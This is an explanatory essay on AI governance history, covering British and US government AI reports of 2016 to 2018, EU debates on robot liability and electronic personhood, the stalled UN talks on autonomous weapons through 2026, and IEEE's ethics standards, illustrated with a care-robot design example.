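The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examines the British government's science policy. It took up AI after asking the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and not getting one. In March 2016 it invited written evidence on jobs and skills, economic benefits, research funding, and legal and ethical questions. It received 67 submissions, questioned 12 witnesses over two days and visited DeepMind in London. On 13 September five members met and approved the 99-paragraph draft report.

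The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) cites the evidence in footnotes throughout, so readers can often trace a recommendation to the people who suggested it. For example, the existential-risk institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, in a joint submission with the Future of Life Institute, called for a commission like the one on in vitro fertilisation that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the early 1980s. Nesta, an innovation charity, proposed something similar, and its chief executive complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would draw up principles and advise on regulation, including any "limits to its progression".

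Such a committee cannot make the government do anything, but the government is expected to reply, usually within 60 days. This reply took 96 days, according to the timeline in the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016).

The White House review was different because it came from within the government it advised. President Obama's science office held five public workshops between May and July 2016, attended by more than 2,000 people, and received 161 responses to a request for public comment. A subcommittee from many federal agencies, co-chaired by the computer scientist Ed Felten, then wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Nineteen of its 23 recommendations were for federal bodies, so the president could have ordered many of them directly, but he left office 100 days after its publication.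 A plan for federal research came out the same day as the report. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which the first report had recommended, followed on 20 December.

The Lords inquiry was the larger of the two British ones. Its committee, under Lord Clement-Jones, received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018) it proposed a code for every sector, built on five principles:

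- AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
- AI should be intelligible and fair.
- Nobody should use AI to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
- All citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI.
- Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

These were meant as a starting point and would need much interpretation. The fifth, for example, would forbid a poker program that bluffs if it were taken literally.

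### Jobs

The Commons committee heard contradictory forecasts. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, and the Bank of England had put the number at up to 15 million. But Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte pointed out that the Oxford estimate covered only what was technically possible, not public resistance or whether a machine would be cheaper than a person. Without choosing between the forecasts, the committee called for better training in digital skills, which would be useful whichever was right.

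Both inquiries heard that low-paid workers were most at risk from automation. Deloitte calculated that British jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more, and White House economists also expected low-wage jobs to be the most affected. Since then, language models have proved especially good at writing and programming, which are often well paid. Osborne anticipated this better when he told the committee that algorithms were starting to do the work of paralegals, junior lawyers and accountants.

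The White House was more enthusiastic about automation than the House of Lords. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was too little of it. Yet the December report by the Executive Office of the President called for "aggressive policy action" to help people who lost out. The Lords, too, wanted people to be able to retrain throughout their working lives.

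### Transparency and liability

The White House team used an example from Moritz Hardt, one of the founders of the fairness workshops, to explain why good intentions are not enough. In it, a website trains a program to spot false names, and the program learns that a first name that appears only once in the data is often invented. This works for most users, but members of a small ethnic group may have real first names that nobody else on the site has, so the program wrongly flags them more often. This happens even when the data represents the population accurately and the programmers are free of prejudice.

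The team therefore put more weight on testing than on explanations. It recommended that federal agencies have evidence that a system is accurate and fair before using it for important decisions about people. It also wanted agencies to review the terms of their grants to state and local governments for such systems. That review could have covered tools like COMPAS, but only where they were federally funded.

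British politicians asked more directly for AI systems to explain their decisions. The Commons committee noted that even experts could not fully explain why DeepMind's program AlphaGo had made a surprising winning move in the board game Go, and that patients might want better reasons for their treatment. It wrote that a new European data protection law would create a "right to explanation", though lawyers disagreed about whether it did. The Lords went furthest, judging it unacceptable to use a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. This standard would have effectively banned some uses of deep learning.

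The White House made no recommendation on liability. The Law Society told the Commons committee that if the matter were left to the courts, judges would develop the law only after something had gone wrong, at great cost to the people involved. The British government had meanwhile proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to accidents a car causes while driving itself, and Parliament passed a law on these lines in 2018. The insurer now pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Lords asked the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, to check whether existing law was adequate for other kinds of AI.

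### Long-run risk

None of the three inquiries made superintelligence a priority, but only the White House team argued at length that it should not be one. The team agreed with the experts it had consulted that human-level general-purpose AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It held that the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, and that governments should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems they already had and fund some research on the later ones.

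This is a good argument as long as such machines are distant. A government that expected them within a few years would have reason to do other things as well, such as testing the most capable systems before release or negotiating limits with other countries. The team partly allowed for this by recommending that officials watch for milestones. Researchers had suggested three kinds:

- A single system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks.
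- One method replaces several that researchers had used for different purposes.
- A system applies what it has learned to new tasks. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might, for example, quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

Language models have since passed milestones of all three kinds, much sooner than "decades" suggested. Britain and the United States announced public institutes to test advanced models in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT made the change widely apparent.

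The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had more contact than the Lords with people worried about the long-term risks of AI. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) lists the joint submission from the existential-risk institutes, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute was a witness. But none of the committee's eight conclusions mentions superintelligence. The Lords concentrated on AI that was in use or close to it.

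### The comparison by Cath and colleagues

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the two reports of October 2016 with a draft report on robots by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. They examined each report's vision of a "good AI society", the roles it set out for governments, companies and researchers, and where its recommendations needed improvement.

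| | White House | European Parliament committee | Commons committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of a good society | AI brings innovation and growth, which benefit society | Robotics follows European values such as dignity and freedom | AI is socially beneficial and Britain keeps its lead |
| Who should lead | Government with private industry | European Commission and a new agency | Government and a standing commission |
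| Main strength | A detailed research plan and wide consultation | Concrete proposals for legislation | An independent commission that would organise public debate |
| Main weakness | Too much reliance on companies and existing rules | Little on AI without a robot body | No plan for following up its recommendations |

Cath and colleagues thought that all three groups had covered the main ethical, social and economic issues reasonably well but had not offered a long-term political vision that connected values, responsibilities and cooperation in a single plan. They feared that without one, companies would decide what counted as good AI, although voters cannot hold companies to account. They also saw a risk that governments would use ethics training to pass their own responsibility on to engineers and the public.

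They proposed a remedy in two parts. First, governments would work with companies, researchers and civil society to start an international process for setting up an independent Council on AI and Data Ethics, which would first describe the future that people wanted AI to help bring about. Second, human dignity would be the guiding idea, since it already had a place in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in European law. They acknowledged that many critics consider dignity an empty concept.

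Cath and colleagues' verdict is largely right about the texts. The White House report ends with the hope that AI will stay "consistent with human values and aspirations", but does not discuss which values or what to do when they conflict. The Commons committee devoted much of its report to skills and research funding. But a select committee's job is to examine what a government is doing, and Cath and colleagues conceded that no one may have been aiming for a comprehensive vision.

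Some of their particular criticisms are weaker. They suspected the Commons committee of favouring DeepMind, the only AI company it visited, but the committee also questioned witnesses from Microsoft and the robot maker ABB. They complained that the White House recommended no specific methods for making systems transparent. Its report describes several, such as feeding a system invented cases to see how it responds, though it doesn't require anyone to use them.

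The proposal is vague about the hardest decisions. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could have appealed to dignity, and the idea would not have settled which kind of error a court should reduce. The five authors also had a stake in one question, which they disclosed, because all were affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute, where the Commons committee wanted to put the commission they praised.

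### China's plan of 2017

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* that set out the kind of long-term strategy the Western reports lacked. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

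The plan set the same three deadlines for ethics and law: ethical norms and regulations for some areas by 2020, a first system of AI laws and safety assessment by 2025, and a more complete one by 2030. Officials were to study civil and criminal liability, privacy and the legal status of AI, and to write rules early for self-driving cars and service robots. The plan also called for a code of conduct for designers and for ways to trace who was responsible when a system did harm.

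The Chinese State Council's plan covers much the same ground as the Western reports, but the State Council also wanted AI to detect changes in the mood of groups of people and help maintain "social stability", which in China includes suppressing dissent. A government can therefore have a clear vision of an AI society that many people would not want to live in. Cath and colleagues could answer that this is why they combined strategy with respect for human dignity. China later made binding rules. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalised recommendations, and its 2023 rules on generative AI required providers to uphold "core socialist values".

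### What became of the recommendations

When the government replied in January 2017 to the Commons committee's call for a commission, the Royal Society and the British Academy were already studying how to govern the use of data. According to the Royal Society (2017), the project's leaders welcomed the government's willingness to draw on expert advice. In June 2017 the two academies recommended a new national body to oversee the field, and that November the government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre dealt with both data and AI, as Cath and colleagues had advised, but it was part of a government department and so less independent than the commission the committee had wanted.

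The centre published reviews of online targeting and algorithmic bias in 2020, then helped write a standard for describing the algorithms that public bodies use. The government had intended to establish the centre in statute but never did. In 2024 the centre was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which suggests a greater emphasis on promoting the use of AI than on questioning it.

In the government's reply, Gyimah and James (2018), the two ministers responsible, called the Lords report timely and well informed. According to Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, the government agreed that its new AI bodies should consult the Law Commission on liability as appropriate. The commission published a general discussion paper on AI and the law in 2025. Ministers did not turn the Lords' five principles into a national code, and in 2023 they issued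 five of their own.

Cath and colleagues feared that the US research plan would be forgotten under President Trump. Early signs supported this fear. In March 2017 the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen". But in 2019 the administration updated the plan and kept all seven of its priorities, including safety and the study of ethical and legal effects. It added an eighth on partnerships with business and universities.

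The recommendation on testing did not become policy until March 2024, when the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to test AI systems that affect people's rights or safety before using them. The second Trump administration replaced the order in April 2025 but kept compulsory testing for "high-impact" uses. Many other people had asked for such a rule by 2024, so only a little of the credit belongs to the 2016 report.

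## Attempts at binding law on robots and autonomous weapons

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted enforceable law on robots. Cath and colleagues compared its draft report with those from London and Washington. In the same years, campaigners and some governments wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Ten years later, the European Union (EU) has a new liability law that covers AI, though it differs greatly from what Parliament asked for, and there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

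### Parliament's request of 2017

The committee formed a working group in 2015, and the group delivered its draft on 31 May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a European Parliament study for the committee. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, steered the text through the committee and signed the Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The full Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017.

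Most national parliaments can propose laws, but in the EU normally only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can do so. Parliament then amends and votes on the proposal together with the member states. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal. EUbusiness explained before the vote that such a request needs an absolute majority, and that the Commission may refuse it but has to give its reasons. Parliament then had 751 seats, so Delvaux needed 376 votes regardless of how many members were absent. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

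Parliament wanted a directive, a type of EU law that each member state has to write into its own statutes. Its main ideas were these:

- An EU register would give each advanced robot a number, which anyone could use to look up the money available to pay for damage.
- Makers or owners of certain robots would have to insure them, as car owners do.
- A compensation fund would pay victims when no insurance covered the damage. People who paid into it might get limited liability in return.
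- A European agency for robotics and AI would give governments technical, ethical and regulatory advice.
- Engineers and research ethics committees would follow codes of conduct. The engineers' code included building in "kill switches".
- In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personality as one option among several, and stated that for the time being responsibility had to lie with a human.

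### Who pays when a robot injures someone

Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, whose medical bills and lost wages come to €50,000. One company made the robot and another operates it. Over months of deliveries, the robot has learned to save time by taking corners tightly, which neither company intended.

| Rule | What the pedestrian must prove | Who pays | Amount received |
|---|---|---|---|
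| Fault liability | Someone was careless, and this caused the injury | The careless company, if there was one | €50,000 or nothing |
| Strict liability of the operator | The robot caused the injury | The operator or its insurer | €50,000 |
| Strict liability of the maker | The robot was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The maker or its insurer | €50,000 if the proof succeeds |
| Electronic personality, with a fund of €30,000 | The robot was responsible under whatever rule applied to it | The robot's fund | €30,000 |

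Under fault liability, the operator and the maker may both escape liability if the operator serviced the robot properly and the maker tested it as well as other firms do. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. An operator that has paid damages can still try to recover the money from the maker.

An electronic person has no income of its own, so the companies would have to pay into its fund. If the fund or an insurance policy covers the full €50,000, the pedestrian is as well off as under strict liability with compulsory insurance. If it covers only €30,000, the pedestrian loses €20,000 unless the law also allows a claim against the companies. Parliament had asked that victims not receive less merely because a robot caused the harm. An electronic person could meet that condition only if it had enough insurance or if someone else, who would then be the real debtor, covered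 the shortfall.

### The dispute over electronic persons

The case for electronic personality started from robots that learn. Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool, and that existing rules might fail to identify anyone who should pay compensation. A robot may also have a maker, a programmer, an owner and a user who all blame one another. If the robot were an electronic person, the victim would have a single defendant. Parliament also considered contracts, since a machine might choose a trading partner and negotiate the terms itself. Supporters pointed out that the law already treats companies as persons although they have no minds or feelings, so legal personality need not imply that robots have human rights.

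In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics, from 14 European countries, sent the Commission an open letter against the idea. Its main organiser was the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans, who had also written the study for the legal affairs committee and had opposed electronic personality there. The signatories denied that it was impossible to work out who was liable for a learning robot, and thought that Parliament had overestimated what even the best robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction. (The resolution does open with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague.)

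They then considered the legal models that Parliament might use. If a robot were a person like a human being, it could claim dignity, pay or citizenship. If it were a person like a company, it would need human beings to represent and direct it. A trust would likewise need a human trustee. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people might use electronic persons to avoid liability, by putting a dangerous activity in the name of a robot with little money.

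The objection about human rights is the weakest of these, because a legislature can give a robot a duty to pay without giving it any rights. Defenders could also answer that companies shield their owners from liability too, and that the law deals with this by requiring insurance and sometimes letting courts hold the owners liable. But under each of these safeguards the claim falls on a human being or a company, which the law could have made liable in the first place. It is hard to see what the electronic person adds, at least for compensation.

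The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies reached much the same conclusion in November 2019. It found legal personality for autonomous systems unnecessary, since existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm. It recommended strict liability for operators of risky technology in public places, such as delivery robots, and compulsory insurance in some cases. It also wanted courts to ease the burden of proof when victims could not reasonably be expected to explain how a system had failed. Parliament dropped the idea of legal personality in a new resolution in October 2020, which asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury.

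### What became law

The European Commission never proposed the robotics directive that the European Parliament requested in 2017. In September 2022 it proposed two other liability directives, one covering claims against manufacturers and one mainly covering claims based on fault.

In October 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace the one from 1985. The old law already made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by their updates or by missing security updates. If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, such as a robot that teaches itself to cut corners, it is liable for the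 harm that behaviour causes. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so nobody yet knows how courts will use the presumption. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased program can't claim under it.

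The AI Liability Directive might have helped in such cases by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a company's breach of its duties had caused the system's harmful output. The victim would still have had to prove the breach. Industry groups argued that the directive duplicated the new product rules and the EU AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against the operator of a delivery robot therefore still depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The EU never created the robot register, the general compensation fund or the agency that Parliament had described in 2017.

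### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. AI researchers added their support in an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute released at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. More than 1,000 people had already signed it, including Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

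The signatories argued mainly that autonomous weapons would become cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, an armed drone that chooses its own victims doesn't need rare materials or large factories. The signatories expected that once one major power built such weapons, others would follow, and the price would fall until terrorists and dictators could get them. They thought the weapons would suit assassinations and the selective killing of an ethnic group. They accepted that replacing soldiers with machines could save lives on the side that owned them, but feared that governments would then go to war more readily.

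Governments discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely, which gave campaigners an encouraging precedent. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the convention's Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group began meeting in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

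The convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. In 2023 the members gave the expert group a new task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements could become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or they could go unused.

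### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require a person to understand what the weapon will do where it is used, decide on the attack with the likely targets in mind, and be able to limit or stop it.

A soldier who fires a missile at one radar station they have identified is clearly in control of the weapon, while an officer who releases a swarm of drones over a city for a week, with orders to kill anyone who seems to be armed, clearly is not. A ship's defensive gun is a harder case. It fires by itself at incoming missiles because people react too slowly, so requiring a sailor to approve every shot would make it useless. But the crew chose to switch it on, can switch it off, and knows that there is usually little around the ship except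 sea.

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put this problem to governments in June 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether the law always required direct control while a system selects and attacks a target, or whether people could exercise control earlier and less directly. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase broad enough to allow the ship's gun and much else.

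The campaign now called Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The laws of war place duties on states and people, not machines, so if nobody could foresee what a weapon would do, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. ThePrint reported that supporters of new rules wanted them partly to close such gaps. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law already applies in full (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In Russia's view, people must control the weapons, but each state should decide how. The delegate added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, presumably by striking more accurately. That may be true of some weapons, but if each state decides for itself what control means, other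 states cannot show that it has broken the rule.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A government can also escape a ban by defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that it would give up almost nothing. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI criticised the British military for reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent", which no weapon did. China's proposal that year covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started.

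The definition that the expert group agreed on 4 September 2026 is broader. It covers weapons, together with the technology that works alongside them, that can identify, select and attack a target with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. According to the UN transcript of a closing session, in den Bosch explained that the purpose a system was designed for doesn't matter, and that the group had rejected proposals to make it matter. He also said that if officers pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, they have determined a specific group of targets. If they specify only a class, such as tanks, and the system works out which tanks to attack, it can still meet the definition.

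In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari considered the final text a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final text requires only that they operate together. Modern armies connect many sensors and computers to many weapons, and the combination that finds and attacks a target can change from hour to hour. Under the new wording, a sensor that might only potentially supply data to an autonomous weapon could count as part of one, and a state might have to review the sensor's legality as if it were a weapon. Sari doubted In den Bosch's claim that the new wording meant the same as the old.

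The rest of the agreed text became weaker at the end. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed a press report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours removing phrases such as "predictable and reliable". Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting, without naming names, that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Still, Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and more than 70 states had by then backed the group's work for that purpose.

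### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed, but its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and some of its information comes from talk in the corridors.

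Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening objections had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. The text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2:00 on Saturday morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30.

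The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, again by consensus and without committing to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms the outcome and describes activists' complaints about Russian and American resistance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed either positively or negatively. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had predicted that negotiations might not even begin by then.

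### Why liability law got further

The most obvious difference is the voting rule. A directive like the one on product liability needs a majority in Parliament and the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A few governments therefore cannot block it, whereas a single government can block an agreement in Geneva. States also vote in the UN General Assembly, where 156 of them supported a resolution on autonomous weapons that Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed.

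Yet changing the rule in Geneva would not be enough, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. If the majority had outvoted Russia and the United States, both could have declined to join the protocol. EU members, by contrast, gave up the right to refuse most directives when they joined the Union. They also had less to lose. A stricter liability law costs companies money, but insurers can spread much of that cost among their customers, and competitors selling in the EU face the same rule. A state that gives up a weapon has to trust its enemies to do the same, and inspectors would find it hard to verify that they had, since a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

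The EU also had an existing law to update. Manufacturers had been subject to strict liability since the 1980s, and extending it to software was a smaller step than creating a new kind of legal person. The Commission tried a less familiar approach in the AI Liability Directive, which failed even though it could have passed by majority vote.

Supporters of a weapons treaty could follow the example of the ban on anti-personnel mines. After the convention's members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada and others negotiated one outside it, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the trade in mines nearly disappeared and many countries destroyed their stocks. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could come sooner than 2028 and have clearer prohibitions, though it would probably start without the states building the most advanced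 systems. It might also be fragile in wartime. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they were worried about Russia.

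## Standards bodies

The weapons talks in Geneva stalled because a single government could block a treaty. Standards bodies don't face this obstacle because their standards are voluntary. Most standards cover practical matters, such as whether a plug fits a socket, but in 2016 the British Standards Institution published one on the ethics of robots, and the engineers' society IEEE began a series on the ethics of autonomous systems.

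### How a voluntary standard is made

IEEE has more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries, and its Standards Association (IEEE SA) is best known for Wi-Fi. A new IEEE standard goes through these steps:

1. A sponsor, usually one of IEEE's technical societies, submits a project request that explains the standard's scope, purpose and need. If the association approves it, the project has four years.
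2. The sponsor forms a working group of interested people.
3. The group writes a draft, which takes between six months and more than three years.
4. A separate ballot group votes on the draft, and members of the public have 60 days to comment.
5. The working group answers the comments and sends any changes back to the voters. According to IEEE SA (2022), the whole ballot stage takes from six months to more than a year.
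6. A review committee checks that everyone followed the rules, and the association's board approves the standard for publication.
7. The standard stays valid for ten years, during which a working group can revise it.

Suppose that 80 people join the ballot group and 64 of them vote, with 45 for the draft, 11 against and 8 abstaining. The draft passes because at least 75 per cent of the group voted and about 80 per cent of those who took a side approved. But the working group must still consider every comment that came with a negative vote (IEEE, 2023). The ballot group must also be balanced so that no single interest dominates, and the *IEEE-SA Working Group Chair Quick Reference Guide* adds that anyone can appeal against a decision.

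Anyone can join most IEEE working groups for free, but voting in the ballot requires membership of the association or a fee. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts, most experts join through their country's standards institute, and the countries vote. Some institutes, such as Germany's DIN, charge for a seat on a committee. The time required is usually a greater burden than the fees. An engineer who spends four hours a week on a draft for three years gives it about 600 hours, which a large company can spare more easily than a charity can.

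### How a standard gains force

A hospital that buys robots can write a standard into the contract and sue a supplier that ignores it. A certification company can audit a product or firm against the standard and issue a certificate, which buyers may come to expect. A court deciding whether a manufacturer was careless can treat the standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

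A standard has most force when a law refers to it. EU product safety laws usually set only essential requirements and leave the technical details to standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies. The Commission checks the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a cited standard, called a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. This is known as a "presumption of conformity". A company may comply in another way, but then has to show that it has met the requirements.

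Harmonised standards are less voluntary than they look. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although private organisations write it. The case was a dispute between an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, and the supplier of stone that had damaged a building.

### "Ethically Aligned Design"

IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in 2016. Its leaders, including its chair, the roboticist Raja Chatila, preferred "autonomous and intelligent systems" to "AI", which they found vague. Volunteers wrote the first draft of the initiative's main document within months. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the general principles committee, recalled in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* that they did most of the work by phone, on a very demanding timetable, and met in The Hague at the end of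 August.

IEEE published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and received more than 200 pages of comments. A second draft, with five new sections, followed in December 2017 and drew more than 300 pages of comments. The first full edition came out on 25 March 2019, according to CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019). It is free to download.

The association's board credited more than a thousand experts with contributing, while *Now Available Ethically Aligned Design First Edition*, a notice from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, mentions an open community of over 2,000. The larger figure probably includes people who joined but wrote little. Contributors to the two drafts came from six continents and included ethicists, sociologists and economists as well as engineers.

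The 2019 edition has eight general principles and eleven chapters, on subjects from privacy to machines that respond to emotions. It recommends that designers treat human well-being as a main measure of success, alongside the usual ones such as profit, and that governments and companies identify decisions that people must never leave to machines. The chapter on ethical traditions draws on Confucian and African thought as well as on Aristotle and Kant.

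Both drafts had a chapter on very advanced AI, but the final edition, which engineers and officials read, left it out and was mostly about ordinary systems. The committee responsible for the chapter, led by Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, had warned that engineers might find it hard to add safety to highly capable systems after building them. IEEE gave timing as its reason for omitting this chapter and those on autonomous weapons and virtual reality. Timing may not have been the only reason, because IEEE's reviewers also considered each chapter's maturity and its fit with IEEE's policies and neutral position.

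### The P7000 projects

The initiative's second purpose was to suggest new standards. By 2019 IEEE had approved fourteen projects, whose numbers begin with P until the standard is finished. The table shows their status at the start of 2026.

| Project | Subject | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | IEEE 7000-2021 |
| P7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | IEEE 7001-2021 |
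| P7002 | Data privacy | IEEE 7002-2022 |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | IEEE 7003-2024 |
| P7004 | Data on children and students | None |
| P7005 | Employers' handling of workers' data | IEEE 7005-2021 |
| P7006 | AI agents that manage personal data | None |
| P7007 | Shared definitions for ethical robotics | IEEE 7007-2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and software | None |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | IEEE 7009-2024 |
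| P7010 | Effects on well-being | IEEE 7010-2020 |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | None |
| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | IEEE 7012-2025 |
| P7013 | Facial analysis | None |

Nine of the fourteen projects led to a standard. The other five ran past IEEE's normal four-year limit without producing one, and IEEE has dropped some of them. The gaps are unfortunate because the unfinished projects included one on facial analysis, where "Gender Shades" had given unusually clear evidence of harm, and one on nudging, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes as suggestions, open or hidden, designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. Many people now worry about AI companions influencing users in this way.

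### A care robot under two of the standards

A company might be designing a robot that reminds older people who live alone to take their medicine, talks to them and uses a camera to watch for falls.

Under IEEE 7000-2021, the design team first describes where and how people will use the robot and whom it will affect, including the resident's daughter, a visiting nurse and a cleaner, whom the camera will also film. The team then asks these people, or others who can speak for them, three questions about their values, each based on a tradition in ethics. The first is what good and harm the robot would do. The second is how it would affect people's character, for example by making the daughter less attentive. The third is which duties people think they have whatever the consequences, such as never deceiving a patient. The team ranks the main values that emerge, perhaps safety, privacy and companionship,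 and senior managers have to support the ranking.

The team next turns each value into requirements that engineers can test. One privacy requirement might be that the robot sends no picture out of the home unless the resident fails to answer within 30 seconds of a suspected fall. If the robot wrongly suspected a fall once a day and sent the nurse a picture each time, it would send 365 needless pictures a year. If it first asked the resident whether she was all right, and she answered 95 per cent of the time, it would send about 18. The drawback is a 30-second delay when she has really fallen and cannot answer. Engineers can measure both the number of pictures and the delay, but whether the delay is acceptable depends on how the team ranked privacy against safety, and testing cannot settle that ranking.

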